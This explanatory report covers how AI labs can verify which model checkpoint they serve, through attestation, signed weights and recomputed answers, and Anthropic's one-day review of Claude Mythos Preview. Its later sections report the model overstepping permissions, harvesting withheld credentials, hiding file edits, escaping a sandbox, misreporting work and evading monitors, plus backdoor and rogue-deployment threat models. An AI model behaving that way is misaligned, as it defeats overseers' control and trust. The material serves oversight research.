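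Most of the work of running a model happens on accelerators such as GPUs, so a report from the main processor isn't enough. NVIDIA's H100 can produce its own report, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that the GPU's memory was unprotected and that data travelling directly between H100s was unencrypted. The unencrypted links are a problem for a model like Tern, which is too large for one GPU, but NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a verifier checking the processor's report and the GPU's together, and *C8s* (2026) combines them into one report for each machine in a cluster.

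*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) argues that running a large model entirely inside a trusted execution environment is impractical because of limits on memory and speed. Blackwell weakens this objection for NVIDIA's customers, but it is stronger for a company such as Anthropic, which also serves Claude on chips from Google and Amazon. Attestation built on NVIDIA's GPUs doesn't extend to those chips, as *FlashProve-Next* notes.

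Attestation hardware has had flaws. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge its attestation reports. Intel and AMD consider this attack out of scope. A history on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists other flaws in trusted hardware from 2023, 2024 and 2025.

An engineer who works remotely would still find it hard to swap Tern's weights without changing the report. Attestation protects less well against a data-centre worker with time alone at the rack, so the lab still needs locks, cameras and two people in the room. *Attestable Audits* (2025) suggests running the same steps on hardware from several vendors, so that the parties can later choose which attestation to trust. But a flaw in any one vendor's hardware could then leak the weights. A lab could limit that risk by using the second vendor's hardware only for occasional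 checks.

### Converted weights, add-ons and prompts

If the lab compresses and compiles Tern for three types of chip, it serves three sets of files, and none of them matches the hash that the directors signed.

One remedy is to convert the model before approving it. The evaluators test the three converted versions, and the directors sign all three hashes. This is the safest order because everyone examines what customers will use, but each improvement to the conversion software would require new signatures.

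The alternative is to link the signatures. The conversion program runs on a locked-down machine and signs a record of the input file, the program and settings used, and the output file. A server accepts the converted file if the record leads back to a hash with both directors' signatures. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Building Trust in AI Supply Chains* puts this chaining at the second of its three maturity levels, above signing individual models. Google's build certificates do much the same for code.

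The lab now has to trust the conversion program and the machine that runs it. A second team can check both by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes, provided the process produces identical bits each time, so methods that make random choices have to fix them in advance. Even then, the record shows only that the approved program ran, and that program may have a bug. Anthropic's mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit calculations could have occurred in code that everybody had signed. Each converted version therefore needs at least a short evaluation.

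It would be sensible for the directors to sign again when compression changes the weights' values, which should be rare, and to rely on linked records when engineers only recompile. Some serving software compresses the weights while loading them, after the disk check has passed. In that case, the attestation report has to cover the program that compresses them.

Add-on weights are small and easy to hash, but there may be thousands of them. If Tern's customers can each order a fine-tuned variant, the lab can manage little more than an automatic signature from the fine-tuning system for each one. But an add-on that the lab applies to every conversation should have the directors' signatures, because it can change the model as much as a new checkpoint would.

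Prompts change even more often. The OpenSSF format can cover configuration files along with the weights, but if a lab put the system prompt in the same signed list, every edit would break the signature, and the directors would have to sign again even to fix a typo. It would be better to give the prompt, the filters and the serving settings each a separate list, with two signers who understand that part. The server would start only if every list had the required signatures. Many systems add the date or details about the user to the prompt when a request arrives, so the hash can cover only the fixed text.

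None of this helps if a request goes to the wrong machine. When Anthropic's routing software sent some requests to servers set up for longer inputs, each of those servers could still have reported accurately what it had loaded. Whoever sent the request has to receive a report from the server that answered it. Tinfoil says its customers' software can check this on every request.

### What the labs have said in public

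No frontier lab appears to have stated publicly that it checks the weights it serves against an approved checkpoint in this way, either for customers or for its own staff. Some may well do it, since comparing a hash at start-up takes little compute, but labs keep many security measures private and outsiders have no way to tell.

Anthropic has come closest. In June 2025 it said it was working on a small, protected loader that decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator. The loader would accept only programs signed by a secure build server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code. This would enforce approval much as Google does on Borg, but for the programs that run on the accelerator. Anthropic said the weights would stay encrypted until they reached the loader, but didn't say whether the loader would check them against a list of approved checkpoints. It called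 the work early research and said it would rely on its cloud providers for physical security in the meantime.

*AViD Workshop 2026* also quotes Anthropic's public commitment to develop a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs so that others could attribute them to a specific set of weights. *FlashProve-Next* notes that signed receipts in general are statements by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. The signatures would therefore be more convincing if the signing key were locked inside attested hardware than if Anthropic held it.

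Google already runs some Gemini models behind attestation. It announced a cloud service for certain consumer features in *Private AI Compute*, and according to a Google technical brief, model servers join the system only after their attestation succeeds. Google makes the TPU chips these servers run on, operates the hardware and writes the software. The service also uses binary authorisation to admit only signed code, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025).

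An outside firm, NCC Group (2025), reviewed parts of this design, including the attestation between the front end and the model servers and the public log used to match the running software with published versions. This is better evidence than a vendor's own description. But Google offers the service as protection for users' personal information, and a guarantee that nobody can read a conversation doesn't establish which Gemini checkpoint was used in it. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a similar aim for its encrypted service, that none of the parties involved, including Cohere, can read customers' prompts or the model's replies.

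These services handle customers' requests. If only staff used a model, the lab would be both provider and customer, so it would have to want the check for its own protection. It has good reason to, since the same employees have write access to Tern's servers whether or not Tern has been released.

Customers can't install these protections by themselves. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys 120 studies of the security of AI services, including 50 proposed defences. None of the hardware or cryptographic methods it covers for guarding against a dishonest provider works without that provider's cooperation. Without it, a customer can examine only the model's answers.

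## Checking the served model from its outputs

Checking a model's answers is useful only if there is something to compare them with. Customers have little to compare Tern's replies with, but the lab's own verifier has the weights of checkpoint 412 and can recompute an answer to see whether that checkpoint would have given it. If only staff use a model, the lab has to do any such check itself.

### Tests that need only the answers

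Most research on outside testing concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many companies sell access to the same open model, and a dishonest provider can save money by running a smaller or more compressed version. A suspicious customer can run a genuine copy and compare its outputs with the provider's. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested the main ways of doing this and found that they mostly failed to catch a dishonest provider.

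The crudest test is to ask the model what it is. The models tested usually gave their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or compression got a reliable answer. The test also generally failed when a system prompt told the model that it was another developer's product.

A second approach is to train a classifier to recognise a model's style. Earlier researchers had told different models apart this way about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same series about 80% of the time. Cai and colleagues trained similar classifiers to tell each of four models from its 8-bit version, but accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, no better than chance.

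They also tried a statistical test that compares many answers from the service with many from the genuine model, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). If both sets come from the same model, answers should resemble those in the other set as much as those in their own. For models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real substitution, stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the compressed version. The test did better on 70-billion-weight models, but when one answer in five came from the compressed version, its power fell to about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate.

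Standard exams didn't help much either. The full Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights scored 78.2% on a general knowledge exam, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. On a set of hard science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher. A provider could also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Some services return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. Cai and colleagues found these the strongest evidence available from software, though they still varied with the hardware. In March 2025, OpenAI offered them for the top 20 tokens at each position, and Anthropic did not offer them. Cai and colleagues concluded that users had no reliable software test against a determined provider, and suggested hardware attestation instead.

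### Better tests since 2025

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test meant to be harder for a provider to spot. The auditor sends each ordinary-looking prompt to the service once, generates about 100 answers to it from a genuine copy of the model, and ranks the service's answer among them. Over many prompts, an honest service's answers should be spread evenly across the ranks. The test detected compression, harmful fine-tuning and hidden system prompts more often than the earlier statistical test, but the auditor had to know the service's settings.

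That assumption is demanding because honest providers choose different temperatures (how random the word choice is), repetition penalties and default prompts, and often don't document them. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this problem. Its test scores how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model, adjusts for a temperature shared by the whole batch, and counts the answers that remain very unlikely. The alarm threshold allows for a range of legitimate settings. In short-answer trials with 200 requests, the older tests never detected a 10% substitution when they had to make the same allowance.

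With 200 requests, the new test detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trial settings. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees. Across 26 honest services, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. That is acceptable for one audit, but a customer who ran the test monthly on the honest service with the highest rate would have about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

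One of its failures is directly relevant to Tern because the substitute was an older version of the same model, the nearest thing in these trials to serving checkpoint 395 in place of 412. The claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B and the substitute was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B. Under typical user settings, the test detected this swap 69% of the time when the old model's answers came from one provider. When they came from the developer's own platform, it never detected a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests, and it detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time with 200 requests. The test also treats some compression as legitimate, so it doesn't solve the problem that Cai and colleagues found.

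### Closed models

Customers of Claude, GPT or Gemini can't download a genuine copy to compare against, but they can compare one seller with another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared the official services with three "shadow" resellers that claimed to offer the same frontier models, and found evidence consistent with false claims at some of them. This method assumes that the official service is running the right model, which is what an approval check needs to establish.

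Customers can also check whether a service has changed over time. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, search for prompts where two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. A small change in the model can change which token it outputs, so repeating these prompts reveals changes at about a thirtieth of the cost of existing methods, without access to the weights. The test doesn't show whether anyone approved the change. But if Tern's lab published a list of updates, and an outsider detected a change in a month with no entry, the lab would need to explain the discrepancy.

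More ambitiously, the provider could attach a mathematical proof to each answer. *FlashProve-Next*, by a single independent researcher, would let anyone check an answer against a published commitment to the model, without seeing its weights or hidden prompt. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, but producing one took about 450 seconds on a GPU, in one of the lighter settings and for a model with 0.6 billion weights, less than 1/800 the size of Tern.

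The proof also leaves room for cheating. At the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass, though it would fail if it sent the whole request to a cheaper model. Tightening that limit to 10% would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) likewise found that proving time depends mainly on the size of the model. Doubling the text from 8 to 16 tokens raised the time for the small TinyLlama model only from 95 to 99 seconds. Proofs like these may become practical, but a lab can check its own servers with much less work using another method.

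### Why the same weights give different answers

A lab can check its served model internally by rerunning a request and comparing the outputs, but the wording often differs even when nobody has changed anything.

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and rounds down to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that up to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a large model does an enormous number of these additions.

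The order depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many other requests the server is handling. The differences are usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may then differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely token, and produced 80 different answers. Cai and colleagues had the same problem when testing commercial services from outside. Over 100 prompts, the services' answers never exactly matched those the researchers generated on their own machines.

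Engineers can remove much of this variation with software that always does the arithmetic in the same order, as long as the model, program and chip stay the same. A lab that did this could test for an exact match. But a company that serves one model on several kinds of chip, as Anthropic does, still has to allow for legitimate differences between the chips' outputs.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

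*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a check that makes this allowance. It is mainly meant to detect an attacker who has taken over a server to steal the weights, but it also detects substituted models and bugs. The company logs each request and answer, along with the model release, the code version and the random seed, a number that fixes the model's chance choices. An isolated verification server then recomputes a random sample of the answers with a trusted copy of the model.

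The verifier doesn't write a new answer, because one near-tie early on would send it down a different path. It reads the prompt and the logged answer together, and at each position works out which token it would have chosen given the words so far. The model gives every possible token a score, and the verifier adds the same random numbers the server should have used. The token with the highest total is the verifier's choice. The measure of suspicion that Karvonen and colleagues use is

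gap = total for the verifier's choice − total for the token the server sent.

Say the verifier's totals are 4.10 for "cold", 4.08 for "chilly" and 1.30 for "warm". If the server sent "cold", the gap is zero. If it sent "chilly", the gap is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If it sent "warm", the gap is 2.80, which would be hard to explain by rounding. One such token proves little, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens.

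This method is much weaker without a shared seed, because the verifier can then check only whether each token is plausible, and many different tokens could be. When the seed was shared in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The check also requires the model's weights and the full prompt, so an outsider can't run it on a closed model.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models of 8 to 30 billion weights. About 300 tokens, a few paragraphs, were enough to distinguish a 4-bit version from the original almost perfectly. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory at 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Mixing two types of GPU made the smallest faults harder to find in the largest model. The simple average then missed a slight rise in temperature and a bug that made the model pick at random between its top two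 tokens 1% of the time. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps recovered much of the lost sensitivity, as did using the same hardware for serving and checking.

Rinberg and colleagues report that their detector would slow the theft of weights through a server's answers at least 200-fold for a model with 30 billion weights. They give two false alarm rates, below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions. The detector classifies each token separately, so at 1% an honest answer of 500 tokens would contain about five flagged tokens, while at 0.01% only about one such answer in 20 would contain any. Rinberg and colleagues also found that about 0.1% of honest tokens got the worst possible score, and added a second check on whether the token was among the model's leading candidates.

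How to combine token scores into an alarm is still an open question. A security team could average them by user, by server or by week, but Rinberg and colleagues say no single choice suits every attack. Keri Warr of Anthropic is an author of both papers, but the main experiments used small open models and do not show whether Anthropic checks Claude this way. The experiments also focused on compression, settings and bugs, so a lab worried about serving the wrong checkpoint should test the method on neighbouring checkpoints before relying on it.

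### How many answers to recheck

Rechecking 1% of answers would add roughly 0.2% to 0.3% to computing costs, because a model processes a finished answer about three to five times as efficiently as it generates one.

Suppose the lab rechecks a random 1% of Tern's answers, and a recheck always detects a substituted answer. Each substituted answer then has a 99% chance of going undetected. If an engineer substitutes 500 answers, the chance that the lab detects none of them is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. On average, the lab detects the first one after about 100 substitutions.

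More generally, let r be the share of answers rechecked, d the chance that a recheck detects a substituted answer, and n the number of substituted answers. If the rechecks are independent, the chance that they all escape is

(1 − rd)^n.

With r at 1%, the results vary a great deal:

| Substituted answers | Recheck always detects (d = 1) | Detects half (d = 0.5) | Detects one in ten (d = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
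| 500 | 0.7% | 8% | 61% |
| 50 | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 5 | 95% | 98% | 99.5% |

An engineer who wanted to avoid detection would therefore swap the model only for requests containing a particular phrase or coming from one customer. If there were only five such requests, the lab would probably miss them all. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, it would have to recheck about 45% of all traffic, even with a perfect test. A better plan would be to recheck a small share of ordinary conversations and nearly everything where a few bad answers could do the most harm, such as sessions in which Tern can change the lab's own code.

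Whether ordinary answers can expose a trigger depends on how the engineer sets it up. If a separate model handles only the triggered requests, every other answer comes from the approved model and provides no evidence of the trigger. If an altered model handles all requests and misbehaves only when triggered, its weights always differ from the approved ones. Small discrepancies may then build up across ordinary answers, where the verifier has plenty of text to examine. Neither recomputing answers nor comparing hashes can reveal a trigger that was already in checkpoint 412 when the directors approved it, and only an audit for hidden objectives could find one.

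False alarms also limit what a sample can show. Suppose Tern gives a million answers a day, the lab rechecks 10,000 of them, and the test wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. The lab would get about 100 false alarms a day, and 500 substituted answers among the million would add only about five real ones. If the false alarm rate were 0.01%, there would be only about one false alarm a day, so five real ones would prompt an investigation.

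### Who controls the check

This arithmetic assumes that the attacker can't influence the sample. Rinberg and colleagues require a tamper-evident log, an uncompromised verification server, and a secret random choice of which requests to recheck. An engineer who knew the choice in advance could serve the right model for those requests and the wrong one for the rest, so the people who deploy models at Tern's lab should not run the verifier or hold its sampling key.

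The verifier should also load the checkpoint, prompt and settings that the directors approved. Suppose an engineer deploys checkpoint 395 without approval and the log correctly records "checkpoint 395". If the verifier loads whatever checkpoint the log names, every answer will match and the unapproved deployment will go unnoticed. If the log names any checkpoint other than the approved one, the verifier should report that even if the answers match.

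The same system can cover internal deployment, in some ways more easily. Staff traffic is probably smaller, so the lab can recheck a larger share of it, and the lab doesn't need access to customers' conversations. Long agent sessions are harder to check because an agent reads files and search results as it works, and the verifier needs an exact record of those as well as the original request.

### Right weights, wrong answers

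Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025 show what such a check might find even when there is no attacker. Two of them were described earlier. In one, the company's software sent requests to the wrong servers, and in the other, a shortcut for finding the most likely words sometimes failed. The third began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use Google's chips. The model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the reply. Other users saw obvious errors in code.

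It took eight days to reverse that change. The routing fault started on 5 August, and Anthropic deployed a fix 30 days later, on 4 September. The fix didn't finish reaching customers on Google's platform until 16 September and on Amazon's until 18 September. For the word-selection fault, Anthropic rolled back the change for one model on 4 September, but not for Opus 3 until 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the same bug. Anthropic declared the incident resolved on 17 September in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025).

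Users had begun reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints, and it didn't investigate until late in the month. Its tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports look random.

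The overall average understated how badly the routing fault affected some users. At first the fault affected 0.8% of requests to one model, but about 30% of people who used Claude Code during the fault had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The routing was "sticky", so a user sent to a wrong server tended to stay there. A verifier that grouped its results by user would have been more likely to detect this than one that checked only the overall average.

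Recomputing 1% of answers might have shortened the search considerably. Of every million requests, about 8,000 would have gone to the wrong servers, and the verifier would have rechecked about 80 of those. Its chance of detecting the fault would have depended on how far the wrong servers' token choices differed from the reference. An automatic comparison could also report only a score, so engineers wouldn't have to read anyone's conversation.

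The word-selection fault is a harder case. It came from a bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code for Google's chips, and the same operation gave correct results on ordinary processors. A verifier that used the same compiler and chips might have reproduced the fault and missed it. Different hardware would have avoided that risk, but Karvonen and colleagues found that mixed hardware makes small faults harder to detect. A lab could run most of its rechecks on matching machines and a few on a different type, checking those few only for large discrepancies.

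Anthropic promised more sensitive quality tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. These tests should catch the next fault of this kind sooner, but they would be less useful for detecting a swapped-in model that answered just as well.

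## Anthropic's review before internal use of Claude Mythos Preview

A company may approve a model too hastily even if it then runs exactly the model it approved. In February 2026 Anthropic withheld an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from most of its staff for a day while a team tested it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), this was the company's first such review before widespread internal use. Claude Mythos Preview proved so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic later offered it only to selected organisations, for defensive security work.

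Once Anthropic judged a snapshot (or checkpoint) of an earlier model ready, based on tests run during training, staff could immediately use it in agentic tools such as Claude Code, where a model runs commands and edits files with limited supervision. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic worried that a misaligned model might act against the company from inside its own systems. So for 24 hours, Anthropic kept the first deployable version out of these tools and let only a small testing group use it.

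### A dozen tests in a day

The testers came from the alignment, interpretability and security teams. Alignment researchers study whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and interpretability researchers examine the calculations inside it. Together they ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, including these:

- An automated audit put the model through simulated situations. The testers also ran it on a variant in which they had suppressed the model's internal signs of suspecting a test.
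- The model worked through a week of real prompts from staff coding sessions while a monitoring system checked its behaviour.
- Security specialists tried to get it to steal model weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.
- Other tests measured how well it could evade safeguards, whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and how much it could work out without writing its reasoning down.

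The team found no evidence of consistent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious system prompt instead of obeying it. However, it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes reported steps it hadn't carried out or submitted proofs it knew were wrong.

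Research leadership reviewed the testers' recommendation before lifting the block, which means the leaders could have rejected it. Anthropic doesn't specify how many leaders had to agree, or whether anyone could overrule a refusal. Its account of the review mentions no outside participants. The testers may well have worked separately from the people who trained the model, but research leaders presumably wanted the model for their own teams.

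The same account doesn't mention anyone checking that the snapshot the team tested was the one staff received on 24 February. They were probably the same file, since Anthropic describes both as the first version, but comparing their hashes would have shown this for certain.

A larger gap is that the account describes only one 24-hour window, for the first version, although staff went on to use several later ones. The later versions behaved better, but more training can also make a model behave worse. It would be sensible to repeat the automated tests on every snapshot that goes into agentic tools, and the whole review whenever a model becomes much more capable or gets much broader permissions.

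### What appeared in use

Anthropic discovered the most worrying behaviour only after the release, while monitoring staff use of the model. It observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal deployment, nearly all with early versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it stopped everyone's similar jobs too, despite specific warnings to be careful. While preparing code for a staff member, it posted internal material publicly on GitHub against that person's wishes. In several cases it searched the memory of running programs and obtained passwords or other credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.

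In another case, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then took further steps to keep the edits out of the change history. That history would have misled a company relying on it to find out who had changed what, which is a practical argument for the tamper-proof logs that Banerjee and Aarne want.

One well-known incident involved a version that staff were already using. In a test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a restricted computer and send a message to a researcher. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

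Anthropic thinks the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. It admits it didn't know how much risk these early versions posed when it first deployed them internally. The final version seems greatly improved, but Anthropic doesn't claim the behaviour has disappeared.

### What a day of testing can establish

Anthropic calls the review a "coarse go/no-go check" on the most acute risks and gives three reasons it missed so much. The automated auditor does poorly at simulating very long working sessions, which were the main concern. Only a few people had access, so they tried the model in fewer kinds of work. The team also had only 24 hours, so it concentrated on blatant failures.

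Bad behaviour was also hard to catch in testing because it was rare. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions (single model responses), and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 1 in 500,000. The table shows the chance that testers would see such behaviour at least once, calculated in the same way as for rechecking served answers. It uses Anthropic's upper limits for how often the behaviour occurs, so the real chances would be lower.

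| Completions examined | Behaviour occurs 1 time in 10,000 | Behaviour occurs 1 time in 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 18% |
| 1,500,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

This assumes that the testers recognise every case and that the tests resemble real work. Replaying old prompts makes the tests more realistic, but staff wrote those prompts for weaker models. Once they had Mythos Preview, they gave it longer tasks and supervised it less. Extending the review to a week would have produced more completions without reproducing that change.

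Anthropic's full assessment of the model, which took many hundreds of hours of expert time, could also miss problems. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes an exercise in which researchers trained a model to start putting bugs into code once it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The alignment audit missed this, but Anthropic's monitoring of model activity detected the harmful behaviour. Audits had succeeded in the three earlier exercises of this kind. Anthropic expects a narrow backdoor planted through poisoned training data to be especially hard to find, so a one-day review offers little protection against a secret loyalty.

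To assess the final model, Anthropic relied heavily on data from internal use, because a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Interpretability work suggested that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Data from real work avoids this problem, but none exists before the first internal release, so the decision to allow that release has to rest on weaker evidence than the later decision to give the model to customers.

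Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that has examined the reliability of the full assessment, argues that current assessments aren't critical because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. That is a fair reason to tolerate a weak check for now, but it will stop being one as models improve.

The review was still worth having because a day is enough to catch a model that will steal weights when asked to, and to give someone the authority to stop the release. Anthropic has promised to repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals on an earlier snapshot and more tests inside the tools that staff use.

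### What staged access adds

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, conclude that testing before deployment is necessary but can't be the main form of control. They want companies to deploy models in stages, monitor them live, handle incidents as they arise and renew authorisation regularly. Under such a rule, approval for Tern might lapse after two weeks unless somebody reviewed the incidents and signed again.

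If a lab stages access by number of users, a short pilot will expose common faults but probably miss rare ones. Suppose each member of staff at Tern's lab generates 500 completions a day, and Tern does something seriously dishonest once in 500,000 completions. A pilot group of 20 people would see one case every 50 days on average, while a staff of 2,000 would see two a day. The lab could instead let many people use Tern early on, with permission only to read files and work on isolated machines, and add write access once a large volume of use had gone well. This would still miss faults that appear only when the model has write access.

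Live monitoring also has limits. In the METR exercise mentioned earlier, the monitor from the early internal deployment of Mythos Preview withstood 5 of 10 medium-effort human attack strategies. An improved version scored 7.5 out of 10, and the best strategy defeated both versions almost every time. In a separate test, Anthropic planted five transcripts of bad behaviour in a day's traffic, and the system's second stage, which selects cases for researchers to read, picked out four. But it did not pass on two real incidents, flagged by the first stage, in which the model deleted large numbers of computing jobs.

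Staff also learn about a harmful action from this monitoring only after the model has taken it. Anthropic accepts that monitoring of this kind is the wrong safeguard against irreversible damage. Staged access is therefore most useful where mistakes are reversible, and a lab should withhold permissions that allow irreversible mistakes until it can block those mistakes in advance.

### A model that deploys itself

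Approval rules are normally written for cases where a person wants to put a model into use. Anthropic also considers a "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which Mythos Preview starts a lasting copy of itself with weaker safeguards and no monitoring. The model might do this without a sinister motive, for example to get around a usage limit that was slowing down its task. Anthropic rates its monitoring as only a weak protection here. It also relies on staff noticing when expensive chips are being used without a good reason.

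The service-specific signature checks described earlier would make it hard for the model to start its own server. But Anthropic notes that the rogue copy could instead be a program with special access to a model that is already running. The weights and their signatures would then be correct, so the lab would need to strictly limit who can create such access.

### Who decides under the current policy

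Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and explain why it is going ahead with them. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve each report and make the final decision on any deployment plans that depend on it. The officer separately approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions.

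This is close to two-party control at the top of the company, and it covers both internal and external deployment. The value of the second approval depends on whether the officer is willing to refuse the chief executive, who is presumably more powerful. The policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. Staff can report possible breaches anonymously, and at least one board member must receive any complaint about the officer.

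After approving a report, the two executives share it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust don't normally have to approve the report, but both must if the case for going ahead depends heavily on a marginal risk argument, which is that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already create.

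These approvals apply to a periodic report and the plans that follow from it, but a lab may produce new checkpoints every few hours. The policy's rules on procedure and governance don't require a review like the 24-hour one before each internal release. Anthropic promised such reviews in a system card, so it could presumably drop them without amending the policy.

Anthropic sets a higher standard in its recommendations for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to them on its own. It expects that once AI can automate research on a large scale, companies will probably need controls or monitoring that stop any employee, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the internal rules on using models. It also wants companies to account for unauthorised modification of their models. These recommendations would cover the executives Banerjee and Aarne are concerned about.

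### When a Risk Report must cover an internal model

A Risk Report covers every publicly deployed model. It must also cover an internal model if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically. The next report must also consider whether decisions to deploy such models between reports still seem reasonable.

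The rule has had some effect. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, the company included two internal models. One of them, for internal use only, was somewhat more capable than the released model Mythos 5. The commentary also lists an instance of unrestricted agents running unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model meets a similar test. The rule sets no deadline for making that determination. Suppose Tern's lab has the same rule and staff start using Tern on 1 March. If the lab decides on 1 May that Tern poses significantly more risk, it can meet the deadline by publishing on 31 May, after three months of use.

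### Two events on 24 February

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, the day Mythos Preview became available to staff. A reader asked online whether this was a coincidence, and whether the Risk Report, which they believed came out the same day, should have covered the model. Another pointed out that a company trying to keep the model out of the report could have delayed the internal release by a day. Nobody identified as speaking for Anthropic seems to have replied.

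The coincidence alone proves little. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required by their RSP*, a post on an online forum, raises a more substantial question about the 30-day rule. Anthropic published its analysis on 7 April, 42 days after the internal release. That would be late if Anthropic had determined in February that the rule covered the model, and on time if it did so on or after 8 March. Anthropic would also have complied if the rule never covered the model, because version 3.0 of the RSP required "significant risks" beyond those of its public models. Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", which could support either view of whether the model was covered.

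The post makes a stronger case about the launch partners, a group of large companies that had used the model for several weeks before 7 April. The policy required an analysis when Anthropic "publicly" deployed a significantly more capable model. One commenter thought the natural meaning of "publicly" was access for the general public, which Mythos Preview never had. Others replied that Anthropic itself had cited this requirement when it explained its analysis in April.

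It is hard to call either point a clear breach because the rule leaves important terms undefined. Anthropic has since reworded the test for internal models, but under version 3.4 the time limit still runs from the company's own determination. Requiring that determination before staff get the model would close the gap. The 24-hour review would have been a natural time to make it.

### The Trust and outside reviewers

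Version 3.2 of the policy, effective 29 April 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a larger role. The Trust may request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must get its approval for the choice of reviewers and brief it regularly (Anthropic, 2026, record of revisions). Version 3.4 keeps these powers and lets the Trust ask for a public or private review of all or part of a report. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic.

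The Trust's power to ask for a review matters because the automatic requirement rarely applies. Anthropic must commission a review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes "highly capable" as a very high bar. Either the model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress must accelerate dramatically, probably because of automated research.

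Outside review also comes late in the process. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to have the full review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later. Under the current timetable, reviewers can publish their objections but can't delay the decision, and staff may already have been using the model for months.

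## OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's reviews before internal deployment

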